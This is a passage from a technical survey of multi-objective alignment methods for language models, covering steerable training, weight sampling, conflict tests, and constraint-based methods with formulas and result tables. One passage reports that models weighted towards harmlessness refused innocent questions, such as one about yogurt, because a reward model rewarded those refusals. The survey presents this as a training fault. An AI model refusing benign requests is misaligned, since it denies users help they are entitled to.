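MORLHF trains directly towards each weighting but needs a separate run for each one. RiC needs only one model but trains it mostly on a fixed dataset. Other methods train a single conditioned model online, using weight vectors that change during training.

These methods share a loop. The developer draws a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ from some distribution $p$ and gives it to the model along with a prompt. The model responds, every reward model scores the response, and the learning algorithm makes responses with a high weighted score more likely. Apart from the KL penalty, the quantity to maximise is

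$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim p}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,J_i\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\cdot,\mathbf{w})\big)\Big]$$

Each MORLHF run uses a single weighting, so its model can learn either to refuse a risky question or to answer it. Here the same run includes some weightings that favour refusing and others that favour answering, so the model can do well on all of them only by adapting its response to the weighting.

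A single training run replaces the whole grid of runs. Lee and colleagues' run took about nine GPU hours, roughly as long as one of their MORLHF runs.

### Where the weights enter

The simplest way to give a model the weights is to put them in the prompt. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, adding a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2" before the user's question. Their method, MO-ODPO, samples two responses, compares their weighted scores, and applies the DPO loss with the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. The reward models receive the question without the added line.

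Suppose response P scores 0.9 on harmlessness and 0.3 on helpfulness, while Q scores 0.4 and 0.6. P has the higher weighted score when the weight on harmlessness is above 0.375. Weights of 0.4 and 1 give the same training signal for this pair, because DPO uses only the order of the two responses. The model can still learn intermediate behaviour, since the preferred response in other pairs changes at other weights. But if one response is better on both objectives, no weight changes the order, and the model learns nothing about steering from that pair.

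Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic-HH and on Reddit summaries. On both tasks, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of rewarded soups, RiC and a prompt-conditioned model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. It did not dominate an average of specialists trained with online DPO, which scored higher on each objective alone but offered worse trade-offs between them. The researchers also used another language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to compare 1,000 responses. MO-ODPO won 3 to 15 per cent more often than its competitors, and its lead was smallest over prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning.

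MOC, by He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, also writes the weights into the prompt, but it adds a constraint. The model's average rewards $\bar R_i$ should come close to the weights themselves. The method maximises

$$c_1\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i J_i \;-\; c_2\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\bar R_i-w_i)^2-\phi\Big\}$$

where $\phi$ is the error that the developer tolerates. The algorithm recalculates $c_1$ and $c_2$ at every step, looking for an update that improves both terms. Doing this exactly would require extra passes through the network, so He and colleagues derive an approximation from numbers that PPO computes anyway. They can train a seven-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

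The constraint helps where weighted sums do badly. In a small test, an agent divides its time between fishing and gathering wood, so its average scores presumably lie close to a straight line. A weighted sum is highest at one end of such a line. Nine PPO runs with different weights produced solutions dominated by one objective, while MOC's solutions followed the requested proportions.

However, a weight is not a sensible target for a reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1, equal weights set a target of 0.5 for each objective. A model that averaged 0.8 on both would have an error of 0.09. That exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, so the second term would push both scores down.

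Panacea, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts the weights into the adapter. It writes the matrix that a LoRA adapter adds as a sum of separate directions, some shared and one for each objective:

$$\sum_{k}\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top} \;+\; s\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,a_i b_i^{\top}$$

Training adjusts the vectors, the strengths $\sigma_k$ and the scale $s$, while the user's weights set how strongly each objective's direction counts. The version in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) has eight shared directions and two for the objectives, so only a small part of it responds to the weights.

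Conditional Language Policy (CLP), which Kaiwen Wang and colleagues introduced in the same year, gives each objective its own copy of some or all parameters and averages the copies using the user's weights for the objectives. The result resembles rewarded soups, but CLP trains the mixtures themselves, with weights drawn at random. Gupta and colleagues report that also putting the weights into the prompt can improve steering further.

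| Method | Where the weights enter | Weight vectors in training |
|---|---|---|
| MO-ODPO | Prompt | Random, with a distribution tuned for each task |
| MOC | Prompt | Random, from a finite list |
| Panacea | Strength of directions in the adapter | Uniform, with extra weight on the corners |
| CLP | Average of parameter copies | Uniform |

Prompt conditioning is convenient to deploy because one unchanged model can serve users with different weights. A mixture of parameters is just as fast when the weights stay fixed, but Gupta and colleagues point out that remixing the parameters for every request takes a lot of computation. Mixtures do give the deployer more control, because the server sets the weights and users cannot change them by editing the prompt.

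### Which weight vectors training should visit

When a developer trains a single steerable model instead of one model per weighting, the wasted compute depends on which weight vectors are sampled during training. Each response is generated for one weight vector, which may be one that no user will request. If the developer samples weights uniformly and users want a first weight of at least 0.7, the share of relevant responses is the same as the share of relevant points on a very fine grid. With five objectives, that is only about 260 out of 32,000 responses. The others may still be useful, since all weightings share parameters and training at a first weight of 0.6 probably also improves the model at 0.7.

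Most of these methods draw weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over non-negative numbers that sum to 1. It has one concentration parameter $\alpha_i$ per objective and the density

$$p(\mathbf{w})\;\propto\;\prod_{i=1}^{M} w_i^{\,\alpha_i-1}$$

The average weight of objective $i$ is $\alpha_i$ divided by the sum of all the $\alpha$'s. The larger that sum, the closer the draws stay to the average. If all the parameters equal 1, every weight vector is equally likely. Equal values above 1 favour the centre, where all objectives count about the same, and equal values below 1 favour the edges. For two objectives, the shares of draws in different regions are:

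| Concentration | First weight between 0.4 and 0.6 | Within 0.1 of either end | First weight at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 13% | 41% | 37% |
| (1, 1) | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| (5, 5) | 47% | 0.2% | 10% |
| (8, 2) | 7% | 23% | 80% |

The best concentration depends on the task. On Anthropic-HH, Gupta and colleagues found that a low concentration made the model either helpful or harmless, with nothing in between, while a higher one made it easier to steer. On summaries, a high concentration made the model harder to steer, and it gave nearly the same responses whatever the weights. They settled on 1.0 for Anthropic-HH and 0.7 for summaries.

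Lee and colleagues saw a similar reversal within a single kind of task. Sampling with concentration (5, 5) was good enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it collapsed the front to a small range for humour and helpfulness. Sampling near the edges, with (0.5, 0.5), restored the front.

A likely reason is how strongly the objectives conflict. Lee and colleagues took pairs of responses from a fine-tuned model and counted how often two reward models ranked them the same way. Chance would give 50 per cent. The rate was 26 per cent for harmlessness and helpfulness, 36 to 38 per cent for humour and helpfulness, and 44 per cent for the quality and faithfulness of summaries. Moving the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 changes which response wins when the conflict is strong, but usually not when it is weak, so under weak conflict the model needs more extreme weights in training to learn to respond to them.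 This explanation fits both sets of results, although neither group tested it directly.

### Sampling the worst-served weightings

Lee and colleagues conclude that a fixed distribution is a poor choice, since nobody knows before training which weightings will be hard. Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training. It writes the weights into the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"), followed by a short description of each objective, and trains the model with PPO. A second component, called the adversary, controls the concentration parameters $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ and tries to find weightings on which the model scores badly. Together they solve a minimax problem:

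$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha})}\Big[\sum_{i} w_i J_i\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\cdot,\mathbf{w})\big)\Big]$$

The two sides take turns. At each iteration the model first answers eight prompts with weights from the current distribution. For each objective, a response gets a score between 0 and 1 that is roughly the share of the other seven responses it beats. Adding these up with the response's own weights gives its result $R_j$. The adversary then calculates, for each objective,

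$$\hat g_i=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\big(R_j-\bar R\big)\big(\log w_{j,i}-\mathbb{E}[\log w_i]\big), \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\,e^{-\eta\,\hat g_i}$$

Here $B$ is the number of responses, $\bar R$ is their average result, and $\eta$ is the step size, which is 0.1 for two objectives. If responses with an unusually high weight on objective $i$ did worse than average, $\hat g_i$ is negative and $\alpha_i$ grows. PPO then updates the model on 64 new responses, with weights from the adjusted distribution.

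Suppose both concentrations are 1, which makes the expected logarithm −1, and there are only three responses. Their first weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and their results are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6, so the balanced weighting does worst. The formula gives −0.034 for both objectives, and both concentrations rise from 1 to about 1.003, so later draws will fall slightly closer to the centre. Each step is tiny, but a pass through 30,000 prompts includes several hundred steps, and their effects multiply.

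If the adversary chose a single worst weight vector instead of a distribution, the model would train only on that vector until another became the worst, and the target would shift abruptly. Limiting each concentration to between 0.001 and 100 keeps the draws spread out. Lee and colleagues describe the update as a heuristic because scoring responses against each other does not give exactly the quantity in the minimax problem. The choice of scoring method matters little, since rescaling each reward by its known range instead produced nearly the same fronts.

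The MAESTRO experiments used LLaMA-2-7B on BeaverTails, Anthropic-HH and Reddit summaries. The table gives the hypervolume for two pairs of objectives on BeaverTails and one pair on summaries, followed by the lowest weighted score over the eleven test weightings on BeaverTails. All values are averages over five random seeds.

| Method | Harmless–helpful | Humour–helpful | Summary–faithful | Lowest score, harmless–helpful | Lowest score, humour–helpful |
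|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 0.76 | 1.08 |

MAESTRO leads clearly on both BeaverTails pairs, and in the plots its fronts match or exceed those formed by eleven separate MORLHF models. On summaries, its lead over Bone Soups is far smaller than the variation between seeds, as one would expect when the objectives hardly conflict. With another reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO collapsed to a single point, and even the separate MORLHF models spread out only slightly.

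Lee and colleagues trained the same model under three fixed distributions on Anthropic-HH to isolate the adversary's contribution. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO covered the same range as the centre-heavy distribution, with somewhat better scores. For humour and helpfulness, it did much better than all three. Much of MAESTRO's lead over other methods on harmlessness and helpfulness may therefore come from online training with weights in the prompt, rather than from the adversary.

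The model also applied what it had learned about weights to a new pair of objectives. After training on harmlessness and helpfulness, it could trace most of a front for humour and helpfulness when only the prefix changed. With the same prompts, its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the fine-tuned starting model's.

The same reward models guided the training and graded the results, so a method might have learned their quirks. Lee and colleagues therefore rescored the harmlessness–helpfulness responses with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO still had the best front, but RiC's fell well inside the fronts of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. RiC learns to reproduce the score labels of particular reward models, which may explain why its advantage did not carry over to other reward models.

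The check also revealed a fault in the training rewards. On Anthropic-HH, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model rewarded these refusals and the new one penalised them, so the half of every method's front that favoured harmlessness got worse on both objectives. All the compute used on those weightings had trained behaviour that almost nobody would choose.

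The KL penalty may be too strong for a single conditioned model. If the model ignored the weights, it would in effect maximise the plain average of $M$ rewards, so each reward would count only $1/M$ against a full-strength penalty. Dividing $\beta$ by $M$ corrects for this, and it improved the fronts. Those runs also relaxed a separate limit on how far the model could move from its reference, which may explain some of the improvement.

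#### Low scores and real demand

The adversary moves training towards the weightings with the lowest scores, whether or not anyone wants them. A low score may mean that the model handles a weighting badly or that no model could score well there, and the adversary does not distinguish between the two. In the four-model example, the best attainable weighted score is 9 when one objective has all the weight but only 5.5 when both count equally, so the adversary would keep returning to equal weights even if the model already scored 5.5 there. In the experiments, scores at the two ends were far above those near the centre, and the adversary concentrated on the interior. It would be more sensible to target the largest shortfall from the best attainable score, but finding that score requires the separate runs that the method avoids.

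The opposite design would fit the distribution to real demand. If most customers want a harmlessness weight of around 0.8, a concentration of (8, 2) puts 80 per cent of draws at 0.7 or above, compared with 30 per cent for uniform sampling and even less for a distribution that has moved to the centre.

Lee and colleagues prove that an average can hide the neglect of a minority. Suppose a change to the model gains one point on weightings that make up 90 per cent of the draws and loses one point on the remaining 10 per cent, which the model already served worst. The average rises by 0.8, so ordinary training accepts the change, while a worst-case objective rejects it. Whether rejecting it is right depends on whom the 10 per cent represents. It may be customers with unusual needs, or it may be nobody, because the developer chose the distribution without evidence. The minimax formulation allows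 any set of distributions, so a developer could confine the adversary to weightings that somebody wants, but Lee and colleagues let it range over nearly the whole space.

### Training the adapters together

Karouzos and Aletras put the weights into the parameters instead. Their method, LambdaMix, keeps the original model frozen and trains one LoRA adapter per objective. For the weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, each parameter matrix becomes

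$$W_0+c\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,B_iA_i$$

where $B_iA_i$ is the adapter for objective $i$ and $c$ is a constant. Rewarded soups with LoRA has the same form, but its adapters never meet until training is over. In LambdaMix the mixed model generates the responses, and the same weights that set the mixture also set how much each reward counts. Both adapters learn from every response in which they took part, so the harmlessness adapter also learns about helpfulness.

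LambdaMix trains with a variant of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. LambdaMix samples eight responses per prompt and rescales each reward within the group before adding up the weighted rewards, so that a reward with a wide numerical range doesn't dominate.

Training uses just four weight vectors in rotation: the two corners, equal weights and one random draw. All four start at equal weights and spread out according to

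$$w_i(s)=\frac{a_i^{\,s/150}}{\sum_k a_k^{\,s/150}}$$

where $s$ counts the updates, from 0 to 499, and $a$ is one of the four vectors, with a tiny amount added to each entry to avoid zeros. The widening is fast. A corner vector gives its objective a weight of 0.77 after ten updates and 0.99 after forty. From then on, half of the training takes place with practically all the weight on one objective. MAESTRO does almost the reverse, since it starts with a uniform distribution and moves towards the centre. A developer who wants only first weights of at least 0.7 could keep the first objective's corner and replace the other three vectors with ones from that range. Training would still start at equal weights, and a vector such as (0.8, 0.2) would need about 90 of the 500 updates to reach a first weight of 0.7, but most of the training would serve the wanted region.

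Karouzos and Aletras tested the method on safety-related questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, scored for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also tested it on GSM8K school math problems with added format instructions, scored for correctness and compliance with those instructions. They compared the method with a prompt-conditioned model trained on the same number of responses and with HoE, which trains a specialist for each objective and then a router that chooses among the specialists and a merged version of them. The table shows hypervolumes.

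| Task and base model | Untrained | Prompt-conditioned | HoE | LambdaMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Olmo 3 7B | 0.367 | 0.440 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Safety, Qwen3-4B | 0.620 | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.791 |
| Safety, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.6850 | 0.7760 | 0.7602 | 0.8735 |
| Safety, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.697 | 0.796 | 0.766 | 0.855 |
| Mathematics, Olmo 3 7B | 0.117 | 0.404 | 0.558 | 0.529 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 0.490 | 0.534 | 0.581 | 0.656 |
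| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.466 | 0.522 | 0.686 | 0.810 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.479 | 0.572 | 0.823 | 0.890 |

LambdaMix performs best on all three Qwen models, while HoE performs best on both tasks with Olmo 3 7B. HoE used 96,000 training responses and LambdaMix used 32,000, so the Olmo result doesn't show which would do better with equal compute.

LambdaMix and prompt conditioning differ more in steering than in hypervolume. Across the full range of weights on helpfulness and harmlessness in the safety task, average helpfulness for Qwen3.5-9B varied by 1.931 points with LambdaMix and 0.300 with prompt conditioning. Average harmlessness varied by 1.982 points with LambdaMix and 0.379 with prompt conditioning. Ten of LambdaMix's eleven settings were non-dominated, compared with five for prompt conditioning. Steering is less regular on single questions. For example, the model's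 answer to a question about manipulative marketing techniques was less harmless with equal weights than with all the weight on helpfulness.

LambdaMix did less well on a third task, rewriting online comments to reveal less about their writers while keeping the wording. On Qwen3.5-9B, its standard version had a hypervolume of 0.386, below HoE at 0.429 and even Panacea at 0.395. Removing the rescaling of rewards within each group raised the hypervolume to 0.438, the best result. The test had only 111 comments, so small differences mean little.

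To find out why the method works, Karouzos and Aletras held parts of it fixed at equal weights during training and then tested the usual eleven mixtures on the safety task:

| Varied in training, Qwen3.5-9B | Hypervolume | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights | 0.8735 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Mixture only | 0.8144 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Reward weights only | 0.7960 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
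| Neither | 0.8203 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

The model becomes steerable only when the mixture and the reward weights change together during training. If only the mixture varies, every mixture learns the same balance of rewards, and if only the reward weights vary, a single mixture has to work for all of them.

The last row also gives an idea of how much covering the front worsens the balanced model. With equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.586 on helpfulness and 8.487 on harmlessness, which alone dominates an area of 0.787. The eleven settings of the fixed version jointly dominate 0.8203, and they lie so close together that each must dominate at least 0.80 alone. A developer who needed only the balanced model would probably have done slightly better by never varying the weights. But the gap is small, and the experiment doesn't show how much the scores vary from run to run.

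### How well does prompt conditioning work?

The results for MAESTRO and LambdaMix seem to contradict each other, but the two prompt-conditioned models involved were trained very differently. Lee and colleagues got the best fronts from a model given the objective weights in its prompt. In Karouzos and Aletras's experiments, such a model hardly responded to the weights, and on Olmo 3 7B one of its eleven settings dominated all the others.

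| | MAESTRO | Prompt-conditioned model in the LambdaMix tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA-2-7B | Three Qwen models and Olmo 3 7B |
| Algorithm | PPO, four passes over each batch | GRPO variant, one pass |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Adapter rank | 64 | 8 |
| Prompts seen | About 30,000 on BeaverTails | 4,000 |
| Weights in the prompt | Before the question, with descriptions of the objectives | After the question, with labels such as "pku_harmlessness" |

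The amount of training is probably the most important difference. A mixture of adapters changes with the weights by construction, but a prompt-conditioned model must first learn that a few numbers in its input matter. Gupta and colleagues found that MO-ODPO's front was narrow after one pass through the data and widened considerably with more training. In the LambdaMix comparison, training used only 4,000 prompts, about a tenth of a pass through the safety data, and a tenth of MAESTRO's learning rate.

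Other methods in that comparison also look undertrained. Panacea's hypervolume on Qwen3.5-9B was 0.691, barely above the untrained model's 0.685. Its adapter's starting values were about ten times smaller than LambdaMix's, which makes each early update change the model less. MOC scored 0.527 on Qwen3-4B, well below the untrained model's 0.620, although He and colleagues report that it beats rewarded soups and RiC in their own set-up. Karouzos and Aletras had to adapt both methods to their learning algorithm, and the same settings may not suit every method.

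The models also differ in their adapters, with two of rank 8 in LambdaMix and one in the prompt-conditioned model. The version of LambdaMix that varied nothing during training still reached 0.8203, against 0.7760 for prompt conditioning. LambdaMix therefore keeps nearly half of its lead without training under different weights, and that part may come from the second adapter or from how the adapters are initialized.

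The prompt's wording may also matter. When Lee and colleagues removed the descriptions of the objectives from the prompt, MAESTRO lost coverage at the extremes. In the mathematics task, the prompt tells the model that it must follow the format instructions, even when the next line gives compliance a weight of zero. A prompt-conditioned model has to resolve this contradiction, but LambdaMix receives the objective weights through its parameters. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy varied by only 0.07 with prompt conditioning and by 0.48 with LambdaMix. On the safety task, where the prompt contains no such instruction, the same prompt-conditioned model varied by 1.2 points in harmlessness, not far below LambdaMix's 1.7.

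More training does not always help. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO with LoRA on LLaMA-2-7B, and the front was still collapsed after four passes through the data. They suspect that the base model's responses differed too little for the weights to change which one ranked higher in DPO. MAESTRO worked on the same base model, perhaps because it uses PPO, which takes into account the size of the rewards and not just their order.

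Neither paper tests the other's method. A fair test would give both methods the same base model and total adapter size, tune the learning rate separately for each, and plot the range of scores against the number of training responses. Until then, LambdaMix has the better evidence for short training runs on recent models, and MAESTRO shows that prompt conditioning can work with more training and a carefully written prompt.

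## Finding the wanted region before training for the rest

Developers who train a grid of models, a set of specialists or one steerable model usually spread the compute over the whole front, because they don't know which part people want. Finding out first can take much less compute. A developer can check whether the objectives conflict at all, set a minimum level for each objective instead of a weight, ask people what they prefer, or infer their preferences from the choices they make while using the model.

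### Testing for a conflict before training

If two objectives rank every pair of responses in the same order, so does every weighted sum of them. Different weights then give much the same model, so one training run is enough. Tsoi and Dönmez examined whether two measurements that take little compute can identify such objectives in advance.

The conflict rate is the share of response pairs in the training data on which the two objectives favour different responses, excluding ties. Unrelated objectives would have a rate of about 0.5. The other measurement uses the supervised fine-tuned model from which training will start. The developer has this model answer a few hundred prompts, scores every answer on both objectives, and calculates the correlation between the two scores.

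They paired helpfulness with four objectives from the human-rated HelpSteer and three from the GPT-4-rated UltraFeedback. For verbosity, they trained once towards longer answers and once towards shorter ones. In each setting they trained MODPO models at five or six weights and used an existing reward model to score each model's answers to 400 prompts.

| Objective paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
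|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.98 | 0.03 | All |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.91 | 0.07 | All |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: longer answers | −0.16 | 0.23 | 1 of 6 |
| HelpSteer: shorter answers | 0.16 | 0.77 | None |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.85 | 0.18 | None |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 0.88 | 0.16 | None |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.81 | 0.19 | None |

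The measurements worked well at the extremes of HelpSteer. Correctness and coherence each rarely conflicted with helpfulness, and training improved both objectives in each pair at every weight. For both pairs, the model with a weight of only 0.1 on helpfulness dominated the other four, so four of the five runs were unnecessary.

Concision had the highest conflict rate, 0.77, and traded off cleanly against helpfulness. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, answers shrank from 202 words to 41 and helpfulness fell from 0.621 to 0.573. With a weight of 0.8, answers averaged 217 words and helpfulness rose to 0.696. A deployer who wants shorter answers that are no less helpful needs only the region around a weight of 0.4, where answers averaged 84 words and helpfulness was 0.628. Lee and colleagues found a similar conflict rate for harmlessness and helpfulness, whose reward models disagreed on 74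 per cent of pairs.

The prediction failed on UltraFeedback, where the second objective got worse at every weight despite high correlations and low conflict rates. The main suspected causes are length and repetition, since these models wrote up to 970 words per answer. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked repetition during generation, including for the starting model, average honesty and instruction-following improved together with helpfulness at every weight. Truthfulness still fell, from 0.595 to between 0.543 and 0.574.

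With repetition blocked, two more HelpSteer objectives, complexity and longer answers, improved alongside helpfulness at every weight, leaving truthfulness and concision as the only ones that didn't. The conflict rate predicts this pattern quite well, missing only truthfulness. The correlation predicts it less well, because it was close to zero or negative for complexity and longer answers. These comparisons use average scores, and some of the differences are small. Tsoi and Dönmez also caution that blocking repetition changes an answer's length, wording and content together. The same reward model scored both versions, so the answers may have become better, or the reward model may simply give repetitive text lower scores.

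A low conflict rate is therefore a reason to start with one or two runs, but it can't replace them. When Tsoi and Dönmez limited training examples to 512 tokens, which removed about two thirds of the HelpSteer pairs, the conflict rate for correctness barely changed, but correctness and helpfulness now improved together only at weights up to 0.4. They also never combined more than two objectives.

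### Setting minimum levels instead of weights

When objectives do conflict, a deployer may find it easier to name a limit than a weight. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, question what weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety would mean in practice. Their alternative is to maximise one objective while keeping each of the others above a floor $b_i$:

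$$\text{maximise } J_1(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi)\ge b_i \text{ for } i=2,\dots,M$$

The usual way to solve such a problem is to give each floor a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge 0$, which sets the penalty for missing it. This gives the Lagrangian form of the problem:

$$\min_{\boldsymbol\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \Big[J_1(\pi)+\sum_{i\ge 2}\lambda_i\big(J_i(\pi)-b_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

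For fixed multipliers, the floors only subtract a constant, so the model maximises $J_1+\sum_i\lambda_iJ_i$. This is a weighted sum in all but scale. Dividing by the total gives the weights

$$w_1=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j\lambda_j},\qquad w_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{1+\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

so a multiplier of 4 on harmlessness amounts to a weight of 0.8. The developer doesn't have to know this weight, because the multiplier changes during training:

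$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ \lambda_i+\eta\,\big(b_i-J_i(\pi)\big)\big\}$$

It rises while the model misses the floor and falls while the model exceeds it. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast.

The invented front from the discussion of grids, where harmlessness is $1-a^4$ and $a$ is helpfulness, shows how this works. Eleven evenly spaced weights gave no model with a harmlessness between 0 and 0.51. Suppose a deployer wants at least 0.25. Starting with a multiplier of 0.1 and a step size of 0.5, and letting the model reach its optimum after every change, the first six steps are:

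| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Equivalent weight on helpfulness | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Harmlessness | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The multiplier settles at 0.31, which corresponds to a weight of 0.76 on helpfulness. In real training the model and the multiplier change together, so the search happens within a single run. The swings around the floor are typical. Agnihotri notes that such methods often oscillate or meet their limits only loosely.

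Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a well-known example of this approach. It maximises helpfulness while keeping harm, as scored by a learned cost model, below a limit. Tsoi and Dönmez used its reward and cost models to compare merged models with directly trained ones.

A floor on an average still allows individual answers to fall below it. In the four-model example from the beginning, B is the most helpful model with a harmlessness of at least 4, but no multiplier leads to it. A multiplier below 1 favours A, one above 1 favours D, and at exactly 1 those two tie. Training could end with a model that answers like A five times out of seven and like D the other two. Its average harmlessness is exactly 4 and its average helpfulness is 7, but most of its answers have a harmlessness of only 2. If the limit matters for every answer, the developer could score each answer as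 1 when it meets the limit and 0 when it doesn't, and set a floor on the share that passes.

#### How MOPO works

Agnihotri and colleagues' method, MOPO, learns from a fixed dataset of comparisons and needs no reward models. Its scores are probabilities. Let $p(y)$ be the chance that people prefer response $y$ to a typical response from the dataset on the main objective, and $q_i(y)$ the same for objective $i$. A floor of 0.6 on harmlessness means that the model's answers should win at least 60 per cent of such comparisons. For given multipliers, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by a factor proportional to

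$$\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\big(p(y)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,q_i(y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose one response has a $p$ of 0.7 and a $q$ of 0.4, and another has 0.5 and 0.8. The first gets the larger factor while the multiplier is below 0.5, and the second gets it once the multiplier is higher. The model then learns to imitate the dataset's responses, with these factors deciding how much each one counts.

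Checking a floor requires more accurate estimates than improving the main objective does. Improving the main objective only requires knowing which responses are better, but checking a floor requires knowing how good they are. An estimate from limited data may be too optimistic, and the finished model would then miss the floor. MOPO therefore uses a pessimistic estimate, which gives extra weight to the responses that do badly on the constrained objective.

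Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on several base models, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters. With three objectives and Zephyr-7B, the scores were:

| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| RLHF on humour only | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| RLHF on harmlessness only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
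| RiC | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO dominates MODPO and RiC here, while PARM scores higher than MOPO on harmlessness. The results with two objectives are closer. On Llama-3.1-8B, MOPO scored 0.48 on helpfulness and 0.46 on harmlessness, while RiC scored 0.41 and 0.47. On Mistral-7B, PARM matched MOPO on harmlessness and beat it on helpfulness. MOPO is thus competitive with the steerable methods at a single trade-off, but each run produces only one model, so Agnihotri and colleagues had to vary the floor to draw a front. MOPO saves compute when the deployer knows the floor and needs no front.

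#### Floors that are out of reach

A deployer who has not seen the front may ask for something impossible. On the invented front, harmlessness can't exceed 1. If the floor is 1.1, the model misses it by at least 0.1 at every update, so the multiplier keeps growing. After 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.5, it exceeds 50. The weight on helpfulness is then below 2 per cent and helpfulness itself is below 0.2, so the run produces a harmlessness specialist that the deployer never asked for.

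The growing multiplier also weakens the KL penalty. Dividing the Lagrangian by $1+\sum_j\lambda_j$ makes the weights sum to one, but it also divides $\beta$ by the same number, so at a multiplier of 50 the penalty has about a fiftieth of its intended strength. The model can then move far from the reference and exploit errors in the scores. If two floors are attainable separately but not together, both multipliers grow, and the main objective loses influence while the two constrained objectives compete.

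A multiplier that keeps climbing at least gives the developer an early warning. The developer can then stop the run, cap the multiplier, or ask the deployer which floor to relax. The soft and hard bounds in Chen and colleagues' radiation-planning system settle part of that choice in advance. If the target for tumour coverage keeps pushing the bladder dose towards its strict limit, the clinician knows to lower the target and keep the limit.

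MOPO largely avoids impossible floors by regularly resetting each one during training to a fixed fraction of the level the model recently reached. If the model wins 60 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness and the fraction is 0.9, the new floor is 54 per cent. But the floor is then no longer the deployer's requirement. If the main objective pulls the model down to the floor before each reset, three resets would let harmlessness fall from 60 to 44 per cent. Agnihotri and colleagues found that results were stable across different fractions and intervals. In a test with limits on answer length, the average length fell within the requested range every time. A deployer with a fixed safety requirement would still have to check that the finished model meets it.

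### Asking people which trade-offs they prefer

If nobody can name a weight or a floor, the developer can ask people to choose between examples. Suppose a user judges by a weighted sum of harmlessness and helpfulness and gives harmlessness an unknown weight $w$. One option is one point more harmless than the other but $c$ points less helpful. The user prefers it if

$$w>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

so each answer rules out the weights on one side of a threshold. The developer can choose $c$ to put the threshold in the middle of the weights that remain. For a user whose true weight is 0.8, the questions go as follows:

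| Helpfulness lost per point of harmlessness | Threshold | User accepts? | Remaining weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.75 to 1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | No | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 4.33 | 0.8125 | No | 0.75 to 0.8125 |

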